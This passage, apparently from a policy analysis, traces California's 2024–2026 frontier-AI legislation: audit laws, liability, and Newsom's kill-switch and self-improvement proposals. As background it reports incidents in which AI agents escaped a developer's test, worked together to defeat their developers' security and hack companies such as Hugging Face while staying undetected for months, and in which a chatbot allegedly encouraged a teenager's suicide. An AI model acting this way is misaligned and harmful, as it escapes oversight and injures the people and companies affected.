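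AB 1405's progress is slightly better evidence that the incidents mattered. According to LegiScan, the bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2025. It was stuck there again on July 1, 2026, and left the committee only after the attack. By then, however, it had also been paired with McNerney's bill, and its start date had moved from 2027 to 2029.

SB 53 can't have prompted SB 813, which became an AI bill six months before Newsom signed SB 53 and almost four months before SB 53 briefly included an audit requirement. SB 813 also doesn't build on SB 53's definitions, since it applies to all kinds of AI systems. McNerney credited the governor's expert group with the idea of independent assessment, although his first AI version of SB 813 came out almost three months before the group's final report.

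SB 53 did give the new auditors something to check. The 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits that state law required, and California required none for AI. The final version also covers voluntary audits of compliance with state law, and for frontier developers the obvious law to check is SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also included the loss of SB 53's audit provision in a list of failed attempts when it explained why the state needed a system for approving auditors. This is weak support for the view that SB 53 was a first step.

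### Who supported the final version?

OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, the day Newsom signed them and after the Legislature had passed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He still preferred that the federal government require technical assessments, because it could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

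The timing made this endorsement easy to give, and the laws don't require OpenAI to do anything. But OpenAI had supported audits before the scandal became public. On July 15, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in, Lehane (2026) published *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which listed independent audits as one of three core elements of a state frontier law. He also warned states against "policy creep" beyond those elements.

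Anthropic backed the bills too, according to a Politico report relayed by Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's June proposal, which the Assembly committee quoted at length, was much tougher. It would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly and give it access to their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and, apart from confidential information, could write largely what it chose. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they judged.

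This was a considerable change from 2024. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that when Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047, one of its remaining worries was that the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for private auditors.

Safety groups had shown limited enthusiasm for SB 813. Encode supported it in July only on the condition that the Legislature could appoint some of the commission's members. McNerney agreed to two legislative appointments, but less than two months later he removed the commission from the bill.

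The Business Software Alliance (2026), the software industry's main trade association, still opposed SB 813 after the August cuts. The group, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the cuts but argued that California should rely on national and international standards and accreditation instead of its own system. It warned that the state's rules for auditors could otherwise diverge from accepted practice elsewhere. TechNet had made a similar complaint about the June version, pointing to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut.

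The objection about fragmentation was stronger in June than in September. California no longer plans to write safety standards for AI systems, only criteria for the people who assess them, and it must align those criteria with existing professional standards where practicable. Developers that don't need an audit also can't face conflicting audit requirements. Fragmentation would become a serious problem if several states required audits and each accepted only auditors it had approved.

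The Business Software Alliance also wanted legislators to decide which uses of AI need outside audits before the state created official auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other groups had written in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. These arguments came from different organizations, but legislators who accepted both could not require audits until there were proper auditors, or set rules for auditors until audits were required.

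### Do voluntary audits prepare for a mandate or replace it?

The new laws have much less force than either of the audit requirements California had already considered for frontier developers:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the bill, including its standard of care | Whether the developer followed its own protocol | What the developer and auditor agree on |
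| Who must receive the results | The public, in redacted form | The Attorney General | The developer |

They do help with one obstacle to a mandate, the shortage of auditors that had pushed the start of SB 53's audit back to 2030. If legislators revived that requirement with the same start date, developers could choose auditors from a register that was already a year old. AB 1405's drafters evidently expected some mandates, because the bill also requires auditors to list the California laws under which they work and protects audits that other laws may require before its own rules take effect. The Legislature had also sent Newsom SB 1119 with its mandatory chatbot audits intact, so it did not see voluntary audits as a reason to avoid compulsory ones.

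On the other hand, the laws give opponents of a mandate an argument for delay. They can ask legislators to wait for the IVO rules in 2027 and for the register in 2028. Some voters may also believe that California already requires audits, especially if they read the CBS headline. The Business Software Alliance, by contrast, fears that companies will buy audits to protect themselves in court and that a voluntary practice will become an expectation. That could increase the number of audits without a mandate, but a developer with something to hide could still refuse.

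The voluntary audit system seems more like preparation for mandatory audits, mainly because McNerney cut the rewards for certified companies between 2025 and 2026. His original bill would have protected them from lawsuits, which would have given them a strong interest in keeping the voluntary system unchanged. The enacted version offers them much less. A company that pays for a thorough audit still has to compete with rivals that skip it, so more careful developers have a reason to want audits required for everyone. Newsom has since ordered the state to speed up both laws, which leaves less time to argue that California should wait.

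## What became of liability for harm done by AI?

California has made it easier for families to sue when a chatbot harms a child, but it has given hardly anything new to the victims of a disaster caused by a frontier model. SB 53 doesn't deal with compensation. SB 1047 did, but even it would not have let injured people sue under its provisions.

### Fines, state lawsuits and private lawsuits

Three kinds of legal action are easy to confuse. The state can seek a civil penalty, which is a fine for breaking a statute, and keep the money. If a statute allows it, the Attorney General can also sue over harm and ask for damages to compensate for a loss. Injured people can sue for their own losses.

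SB 53 fines a company up to $1 million for breaking the act's rules, whether or not anyone dies. When Newsom signed it, the local newsroom San Francisco Public Press treated the fines as if they were compensation, calculating that the maximum for a disaster that kills 50 people "pencils out to $20,000 per life". But the victims' families could still sue for their full losses under other laws.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have allowed fines and state lawsuits over harm. Its enforcement section would have let the Attorney General seek both ordinary damages and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund. The section didn't specify whether the Attorney General had to pass damages on to victims, and it gave victims no right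 to sue.

The bill would also have helped victims in less direct ways. It would have left other laws in place and voided contract terms that made customers waive or take on a developer's liability for violations. If a group of companies had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability, a court could have made the whole group pay. Before using a model beyond testing, developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. A company can't sue if it doesn't know whose AI attacked it. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

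To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer managed the risks. The comparison could have raised the standard over time, since a protocol that looked good in 2026 might have fallen behind those of competitors by 2028.

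SB 53 has none of this. Only the Attorney General can sue under it, and only for fines, except that whistleblowers can sue an employer who punishes them.

### What can victims do under existing law?

A person harmed by AI can sue under California's ordinary negligence law, without a special AI law. A company that fails to take reasonable care has to pay for the harm this causes. The victim must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, broke it, and caused the loss. Product liability is stricter, because the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful.

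Negligence and product liability law both have gaps for AI. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, but that was an early ruling, and California courts don't have to follow it. California courts also usually refuse damages for financial losses, such as lost business, unless the victim was injured or had property damaged. And it is hard to prove what a careful developer would have done because there are few accepted standards.

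Since January 1, 2026, a law called AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), a law firm's client note. The law isn't limited to chatbots, so it would also apply after a catastrophe. But it doesn't create a new right to sue, and a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

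Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable may be the most useful of these defenses for frontier developers, because their models sometimes do things nobody expected. But this defense is getting weaker, because after the attack on Hugging Face, a developer will find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking out of a test.

### Who would pay for $200 million of damage?

Take again the AI agent that breaks into a hospital company's network, copies patient records and causes $200 million in damage without hurting anyone. Suppose the agent escaped from a large developer's test and also disabled computer systems. The computing power used to train the model cost $150 million, and the developer had promised in its published safety documents to keep such tests off the internet.

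If SB 1047 had become law, the Attorney General could have sued over the broken promise, because the bill required developers to carry out their safety protocols as written. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the training cost, or $15 million, and $45 million for a later violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. A claim that the developer had failed to take reasonable care would have been harder to win, because that duty concerned the risk of critical harm, which for a cyberattack meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state would have had to show that the developer had created an unreasonable risk of something much worse than what happened.

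Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the developer broke its own framework. That is half of one percent of the hospital company's loss, and the hospital company wouldn't get any of it. If the developer had promised nothing specific about internet access, it might not have violated the law.

The hospital company's best option is an ordinary negligence suit. The developer was running the agent itself, so it can't blame a customer, and AB 316 stops it from blaming the agent. The developer's published framework would be useful evidence of what it thought was reasonable. The two sides would probably fight hardest over the amount of damages. The cost of repairing damaged systems should count, but the developer would argue that lost income and the cost of notifying patients were purely financial losses and so shouldn't. A product liability claim looks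 weaker because the developer had not yet put the agent on the market.

| | Who could sue | Ground | Most they could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, had it become law | Attorney General | The developer broke a duty in the bill and this caused the harm | $15 million for a first violation, up to $200 million in damages, and possibly punitive damages |
| SB 53 | Attorney General | The developer broke its published framework | $1 million per violation |
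| Existing law | The hospital company | Negligence | Up to $200 million, less any losses the court treats as purely financial, and possibly punitive damages |

The hospital company could therefore still sue after the veto of SB 1047. But the veto denied the state the power to sue for the same loss, and left the company without a set of legal duties that it could have cited in court.

### SB 813 went from immunity to evidence

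The most ambitious liability proposal of the 2025–26 session, SB 813, would have reduced developers' liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the certificates in the bill's first AI version as giving "civil immunity". If the developer in the example had held one, the hospital company could have lost its case even after proving that the developer was careless.

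The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the presumption of reasonable care that replaced this immunity. The presumption offered developers much less protection than its name suggests, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, though a certificate might still have impressed a jury.

In July 2026, with the presumption gone, McNerney agreed to a clause on lawsuits over harm from developing, modifying or using AI. Under the clause, the fact that someone has audited the system against a standard published under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The July text added that a company would not be liable solely for failing to meet one of these standards.

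The enacted law keeps the rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive. A good audit would support the developer's case, while one that found problems the developer then ignored would support the hospital company's. SB 1047 had used nearly the same words about its own tests of reasonable care.

### Families gained new rights to sue

Unlike SB 53, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people sue if a violation injures them. It entitles them to a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

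People rarely sue over small losses, but the $1,000 minimum gives them more reason to, and the claims can add up. If 20,000 users each had a valid claim over one violation, the operator would owe at least $20 million, 20 times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that SB 243 had drawn attention for this reason.

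In his message vetoing the stricter AB 1064, reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were so broad they might amount to a ban on children using these products. He did not object to lawsuits, and he promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year. He had made a similar promise when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill that followed that veto, SB 53, had no liability provisions, but the one that followed the AB 1064 veto did.

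That bill was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, producing sexually explicit material or romantic roleplay for them, flattering them excessively, or manipulating them in ways that isolate them from friends and family. It also requires operators to undergo independent audits, apparently the first audit mandate for AI products in California.

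Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). These private suits can cover only four subjects, according to the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*: crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. So a family probably can't sue merely because an operator skipped its risk assessment or audit. The June version of AB 2023, an almost identical bill, had no such limit on private suits.

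Families may also have lost the $1,000 minimum in damages. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, which carried that minimum, and the June version of AB 2023 offered harmed children actual and punitive damages but no minimum. A child with a serious injury has more grounds to sue than before, but the lack of a minimum may discourage suits over minor injuries.

The details of the duties will matter in court. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, wrote that when a threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If they are right, an operator that offered the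 crisis line but did not notify a parent may have complied.

Adam's Law probably covers some frontier developers. Its definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the product can do, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. That is a slight exaggeration, because even a company that excludes children must determine its users' ages and publish how it does so.

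Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027, so nobody has sued over them yet. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in 2025 without relying on any of these laws. In a similar case after July 2027, a family could cite specific statutory duties and would depend less on persuading a court that a chatbot is a product.

### Why children and not catastrophes?

California has often created liability for harms whose victims are easy to imagine. Cease and colleagues list laws from 2024 and 2025 that let people claim compensation when someone copies their voice or likeness without consent, and another that made platforms more liable for helping spread deepfake pornography. The state has passed nothing similar for people harmed by a cyberattack or biological weapon that a frontier model made possible.

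SB 53 can't explain the progress on chatbots, which began before Newsom signed it. By December 2024, a family had sued Character.AI after one of its chatbots allegedly encouraged a teenager to self-harm. Padilla and another senator introduced SB 243 the following month. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says the bill gained more attention after Adam Raine's death and news reports about Meta's chatbots, both of which also came before the signing.

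Liability for frontier developers had already dropped out of the debate with the veto of SB 1047, so SB 53 did not start the stall in legislation on catastrophic harm either. SB 53 may have prolonged the stall by making the issue look settled, but fear of another veto would explain the lack of new bills just as well.

Industry opposition is part of the answer. According to San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047. But industry opposed the chatbot bills too. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association fought AB 2023, while the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, wanted it to be stronger, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* and the Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 1119 still kept private lawsuits, and it passed 39–0 in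 the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly in the final votes.

The difference may be how much the biggest companies had to lose. OpenAI supported Adam's Law after what a source described to Forlini as "moments of intense negotiation". Families were already suing OpenAI under ordinary law, so the new law added less risk than it might seem and made the company's obligations clearer. A company can also survive paying damages to one family, or even many, but a claim for a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

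Real victims and pending lawsuits probably explain more than either SB 53 or lobbying. The Raines publicly supported the law named after their son. Legislators could also base rules about crisis lines and parental notice on what had allegedly gone wrong. For catastrophic harm, they would have to define reasonable care before any such harm had occurred, which was one of the main difficulties with SB 1047.

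The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have changed this, because the company was a real victim of a frontier developer's agents. But the Legislature had only about seven weeks left in its session, and a hacked technology company is a less sympathetic plaintiff than grieving parents. The 2027 bills will be a fairer test of whether the attack made a difference.

Liability may also be poorly suited to catastrophes. A developer that caused $100 billion in damage might be unable to pay most of it, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company fear losing more than it owns. Someone who worries mainly about disasters of that size would want the state to catch dangerous models before release. Anthropic took that approach in June 2026, when it proposed outside testing and a government power to block releases.

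## Why did the governor who vetoed SB 1047 call for mandatory standards two years later?

Judging by the timing and the reasons he gave, Newsom probably changed his position because of the summer's incidents and because the leaders of AI companies had begun to ask for a slowdown. His expected run for president may also have contributed. So far he has set earlier deadlines for two existing laws and published recommendations for new ones. Neither step gives developers new duties.

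### The September order

On September 18, 2026, nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) under SB 813, eight months before the law's deadline. He also told the agency to prepare the register of AI auditors by December 1, 2027, 13 months before AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from the audits it covers.

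The rest of the order was a request for advice. By November 16, the agency had to report on at least four possible changes to the law:

- making large frontier developers keep IVOs on site in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having someone independent verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file, under standards that an IVO considers adequate;
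- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported.

Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) noted that some of these ideas, including the kill switch, came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order did not itself require a shutoff.

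Newsom asked the agency whether the changes were technically feasible and likely to work, not whether California needed them. The report that followed is therefore good evidence of what he wanted by September, but weaker evidence that the state needs stronger rules.

Newsom named four outside advisers on September 23: Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford University, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. They had less than eight weeks, while the group he appointed after the 2024 veto had taken almost nine months.

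### What the agency recommended

The agency published its 85-page report on November 18. The table combines the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) with the more detailed account in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story that the local news site Lost Coast Outpost republished.

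| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | November 2026 report (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards written by the state |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for a wider range of incidents |
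| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement | Developer must show it can do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | No specific rule | State can cap it |

On all five subjects, the agency went further than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The agency wants the state to write the standards, with reference to national and international ones, whereas SB 1047 left each developer to write its own protocol. A written standard is easier to enforce than "reasonable care" because both sides know in advance what the law requires. It is also harder to write well, and it can go out of date within months. Anthropic praised SB 53 in 2025 for avoiding prescriptive technical mandates, and these standards could easily become such mandates.

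It is unclear who would have to meet the mandatory standards. Newsom's office promised baseline standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, that includes a two-person startup, which even SB 1047 would not have covered. Most of the announcement is about powerful models, so a bill would probably be narrower.

The agency wants outsiders to test and verify models from training onward, not just once a year. The early start matters because an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an internal test.

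The agency also addressed a weakness of SB 813, which lets developers choose and pay their own assessors. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. The agency recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or lack expertise, and suggested that it consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would reduce that pressure more than licensing alone, under which a company could still hire the friendliest licensed auditor.

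**Incident reports.** The wider list of incidents probably matters more than the shorter deadline, because a deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't have to report the event. A 48-hour deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face would have let the state intervene only if OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was happening. The irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May is a better argument for the change, provided the new list covers such warning signs.

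The agency recommended two different things that press coverage called a "kill switch." The first is a developer's technical ability to stop its own model, which SB 1047 would have required. The second is the government's legal power to order the developer to do so. SB 1047 did not give any agency that power, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order. According to the Lost Coast Outpost story, the state would use its power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

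A company whose agents are attacking banks already has strong reasons to stop them, so refusals to obey a shutdown order may be rare. The harder case is when the company thinks its model is safe and the state disagrees. An emergency order would then cut off paying customers based on a disputed judgment, and the state would need staff who understood the model well enough to make that judgment. A developer also could not shut down copies of an open model that other people are running, and SB 1047's shutdown requirement had excluded those copies.

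**Recursive self-improvement.** Recursive self-improvement means that an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The worry is that people could lose sight of what they are building. The agency recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the practice. SB 1047 had no similar provision, and Newsom's September order did not mention the subject.

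The two parts seem to fit together. Suppose a developer disclosed that AI agents running their own experiments used 10 percent of its research computing in January and 40 percent in June. The state could then track that share and, if necessary, cap it. But agents that fix bugs and agents that design a new model can use the same computers, so a limit on computing power might stop a lot of harmless work. A developer could also dispute which experiments count.

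Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, described this part of the report as a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom's office described it as a power to impose a cap. A ban would bind companies as soon as it took effect, whereas a future governor could choose not to use a power to impose a cap.

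### What it restored and what it left out

The agency also recommended extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The September 2025 cuts had removed contractors from SB 53. Newsom's staff apparently helped refine that text, so he may now be asking to restore coverage of contractors that his office helped remove.

The agency proposed funding CalCompute, the public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. According to the bill summary on Legiplex, a legislation database, SB 1047 would have created CalCompute only if the Legislature provided money in a budget act. SB 53 has the same condition. The surcharge would provide some money, though perhaps not much. A 10 percent surcharge would raise $100 million a year only if companies spent $1 billion a year on audits.

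Neither the governor's summary nor the CalMatters story mentions liability or larger fines. This is the one area where SB 1047 was clearly tougher, since it provided for state lawsuits for damages and much larger penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta is testing his existing powers instead. In the week of the report, he sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, turning the inquiry he began in the summer into a court case.

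### How much of the veto has Newsom taken back?

Newsom can claim some consistency, since his 2024 veto message accepted enforceable safety rules in principle but asked for evidence first. By September 2026 he had his experts' 2025 report and a list of real incidents, so his demand for evidence was no longer a reason to delay.

His complaint that SB 1047 ignored the context in which people use a model is much harder to reconcile with the November recommendations, which also ignore that context. Independent testing would start during training, before the model has any customers, and the rules on recursive self-improvement depend on how a company builds a model rather than where anyone uses it. If context was a good reason to veto SB 1047, it is also a good reason to reject much of the November report.

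The same goes for the objection that SB 1047 would hold back innovation. A state that can halt a model or limit how a company does its research has far more power over innovation than that bill would have given it. In the November announcement, Government Operations Secretary Nick Maduros dismissed the conflict between safety and innovation, calling them "two sides of the same coin", which is roughly what SB 1047's supporters had said in 2024.

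### What changed his mind?

Newsom gave his reasons in the opening clauses of the September order. He cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked together to defeat their developers' security and hack other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He also cited calls, including from company leaders, for slower development and stricter regulation, and the lack of federal action.

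The incidents best explain what he asked for. His fourth question to the agency was whether the law could cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", which describes the gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed in SB 53. The members of Congress who urged a veto in 2024 had called the risks behind SB 1047 extreme and hypothetical. By 2026, the cases involving biological weapons had made those risks harder to describe that way.

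But the incidents don't fully explain the timing. In the seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Newsom announced a state program for AI cyber defense and signed two laws that left audits voluntary. His order came only after two turbulent weeks in the industry. According to Kuang, a researcher resigned from Anthropic early in September and warned that the technology could "kill all humans", and his former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and several other industry leaders endorsed this. Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI in a Politico interview published on September 17, and signed the order the next day.

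The industry's own alarm may have made it politically safe for the governor to act. In 2024 he could expect a fight with most of the big developers. Two years later, some of their leaders were asking for restraint, and it would have been odd for him to object that rules might slow them down.

Part of the sequence has a simpler explanation, which is that a governor can sign or veto only the bills that legislators send him. They had sent him bills on voluntary audits for AI in general, so signing those on September 9 doesn't prove that he still opposed mandates that day. Their regular session was over, so an executive order was the main tool he had left.

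#### The companies

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, removed another obstacle when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI went further in October. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to enact safety and security requirements and to make developers secure the systems they control. The requirements would also cover companies that host models, businesses that build products on them, and users. OpenAI also supported stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and "pacing", a mixture of government measures and agreements between companies to keep safety work in step with what the models can do.

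That is far from OpenAI's position in 2024, but the company could still disagree with the agency. It wants "harmonized frameworks", which suggests that it would resist separate Californian standards. A government could also strengthen a public testing institute without requiring anyone to use it. OpenAI promised detailed proposals on pacing later, so the October paper does not settle whether the company would accept a state power to cap recursive self-improvement.

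Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was encouraged that the November report had advanced discussion of matters such as independent evaluation, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. He did not endorse the agency's list in that comment, although the list overlaps with Anthropic's own June proposal. Company support will be easier to judge once a bill includes definitions and penalties.

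#### Washington

Newsom thought it was up to California to act because the federal government had not. But Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 either, so federal inaction does little to explain why he changed his mind in 2026.

His claim that federal action "is not forthcoming" was a reasonable prediction, though slightly too definite. Four days before the order, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But in late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. President Trump had called the demands for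 a slowdown a "conspiracy".

#### Newsom's ambitions

The Lost Coast Outpost story describes Newsom as widely expected to run for president. He promoted the November recommendations on a trip to Washington, attacked Trump in the announcement, and invited Congress to adopt California's framework. CNBC's *California Gov. Newsom issues executive order to rein in AI* (Papp, 2026) reported that Democrats with presidential ambitions had been among the loudest supporters of stricter AI rules in the preceding weeks. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, for example, had called for third-party oversight of frontier models.

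Some of this probably influenced him, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ambition alone is also a poor explanation, because it could have led him to support or oppose regulation. In 2024 prominent California Democrats wanted a veto, but by September 2026, Papp wrote, Democrats had largely rallied behind stricter regulation. A politician who wanted his party's nomination had reason to change sides even if his private view of the risks had not changed.

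Newsom will also avoid most of the difficult work. His term ends on January 4, 2027, before both deadlines he set for the agency. Someone else will have to write the standards, find the staff, and decide whether to shut down a model that millions of people use. His successor can also withdraw the order.

### Who will turn the recommendations into bills?

On December 5, 2026, the various measures stood as follows.

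| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law | SB 53; SB 813's system for approving IVOs; AB 1405's register of auditors |
| Ordered | Earlier deadlines for carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| Recommended by the agency | State standards, mandatory testing, 48-hour incident reports, emergency shutdown authority, a power to cap recursive self-improvement |
| Announced by legislators | Becker's "pacing" bill; McNerney's bill on standards and evaluations |
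| Planned by Newsom | A further executive order in the week of December 7 |

Legislators had begun to act before the report came out. They questioned AI executives again in October, when Saurous testified in the Senate, and some called for a comprehensive set of safeguards. On October 20, Senator Josh Becker announced a bill to "pace" AI development. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another republished CalMatters story, calls it the first of its kind. After the report, McNerney committed to a bill to establish AI safety standards and require safety evaluations.

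McNerney's promise is the more revealing of the two because he had given up state standards only three months earlier to get SB 813 passed. He was now proposing both standards and mandatory evaluations, so he presumably thinks more legislators would vote for them.

Neither bill has a number yet. The old Legislature had finished its regular work, and members of the new one cannot introduce bills until they take their seats on December 7. At an event in San Francisco on December 1, Newsom said that four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the November report. Becker and McNerney may be two of the four.

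At the same event, Newsom announced the order planned for the following week. He said it would "amplify" the draft bills and let agencies start administrative work early, so they could move quickly if the bills passed. A governor can use such an order to have agencies plan, hire and prepare drafts, but not to make a company submit to a test that no statute requires. When a questioner asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom replied that he was doing his job of leading his own.

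### What will Becerra do?

The decision is largely up to Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor. As a candidate in September, he had made no commitment to new rules for frontier developers. By November 19, he had called the agency's report a starting point and promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America.

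His list includes four of the agency's five main recommendations but omits the power to cap recursive self-improvement. He may have left it out for brevity, since he also said he would build on the report. But a cap would interfere more directly with how companies do research than anything on his list, and he has not publicly committed to it.

Advocates are pressing both men to hurry. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party audits of frontier AI, asked Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the advocacy group Secure AI Project wanted Newsom and the Legislature to act at once. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if the proposals became law. Newsom's office collected these reactions in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), so they can't be used to judge how much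 opposition a bill would meet. The trade associations that fought SB 53 do not yet have a specific text to oppose.

### A special session or ordinary bills?

A governor can call the Legislature into special session by proclamation, and legislators may then pass laws only on the subjects the governor has listed. Newsom raised the idea in September, but his own timetable made it difficult. He gave the agency until November 16 to report, and the outgoing Legislature's term ended two weeks later. Newsom now accepts that Becerra is more likely than he is to call a session.

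Under California's constitution, an ordinary law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. The Lost Coast Outpost story is therefore not quite right in reporting that new laws from a special session would take effect immediately. If Becerra called a session in January 2027 and it ended on February 26, its laws would take effect on May 28. An ordinary bill he signed in the regular 2027 session would take effect seven months later, on January 1, 2028.

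An urgency bill could take effect immediately in either kind of session if two-thirds of each house voted for it. SB 813 passed in August with far more than two-thirds, but a bill with mandatory testing and a shutdown power will presumably lose some of those votes.

Newsom has almost no chance of signing any of these bills. In a regular session, neither house can act on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members agree to waive the wait. For a bill introduced on December 7, that day is January 7, three days after he leaves office. The rule doesn't apply in a special session, but he would have less than a month to get a complicated bill through a Legislature whose members had just taken their seats.

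Speed would also matter less for audits than for the other proposals. The agency doesn't have to publish its criteria for IVOs until May 1, 2027, and must then review applications. A law that took effect on May 28 could shorten the deadline for incident reports immediately, but legislators would probably have to delay mandatory testing until the state had approved someone to do it.

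## Did SB 53 become a floor or a ceiling beyond California?

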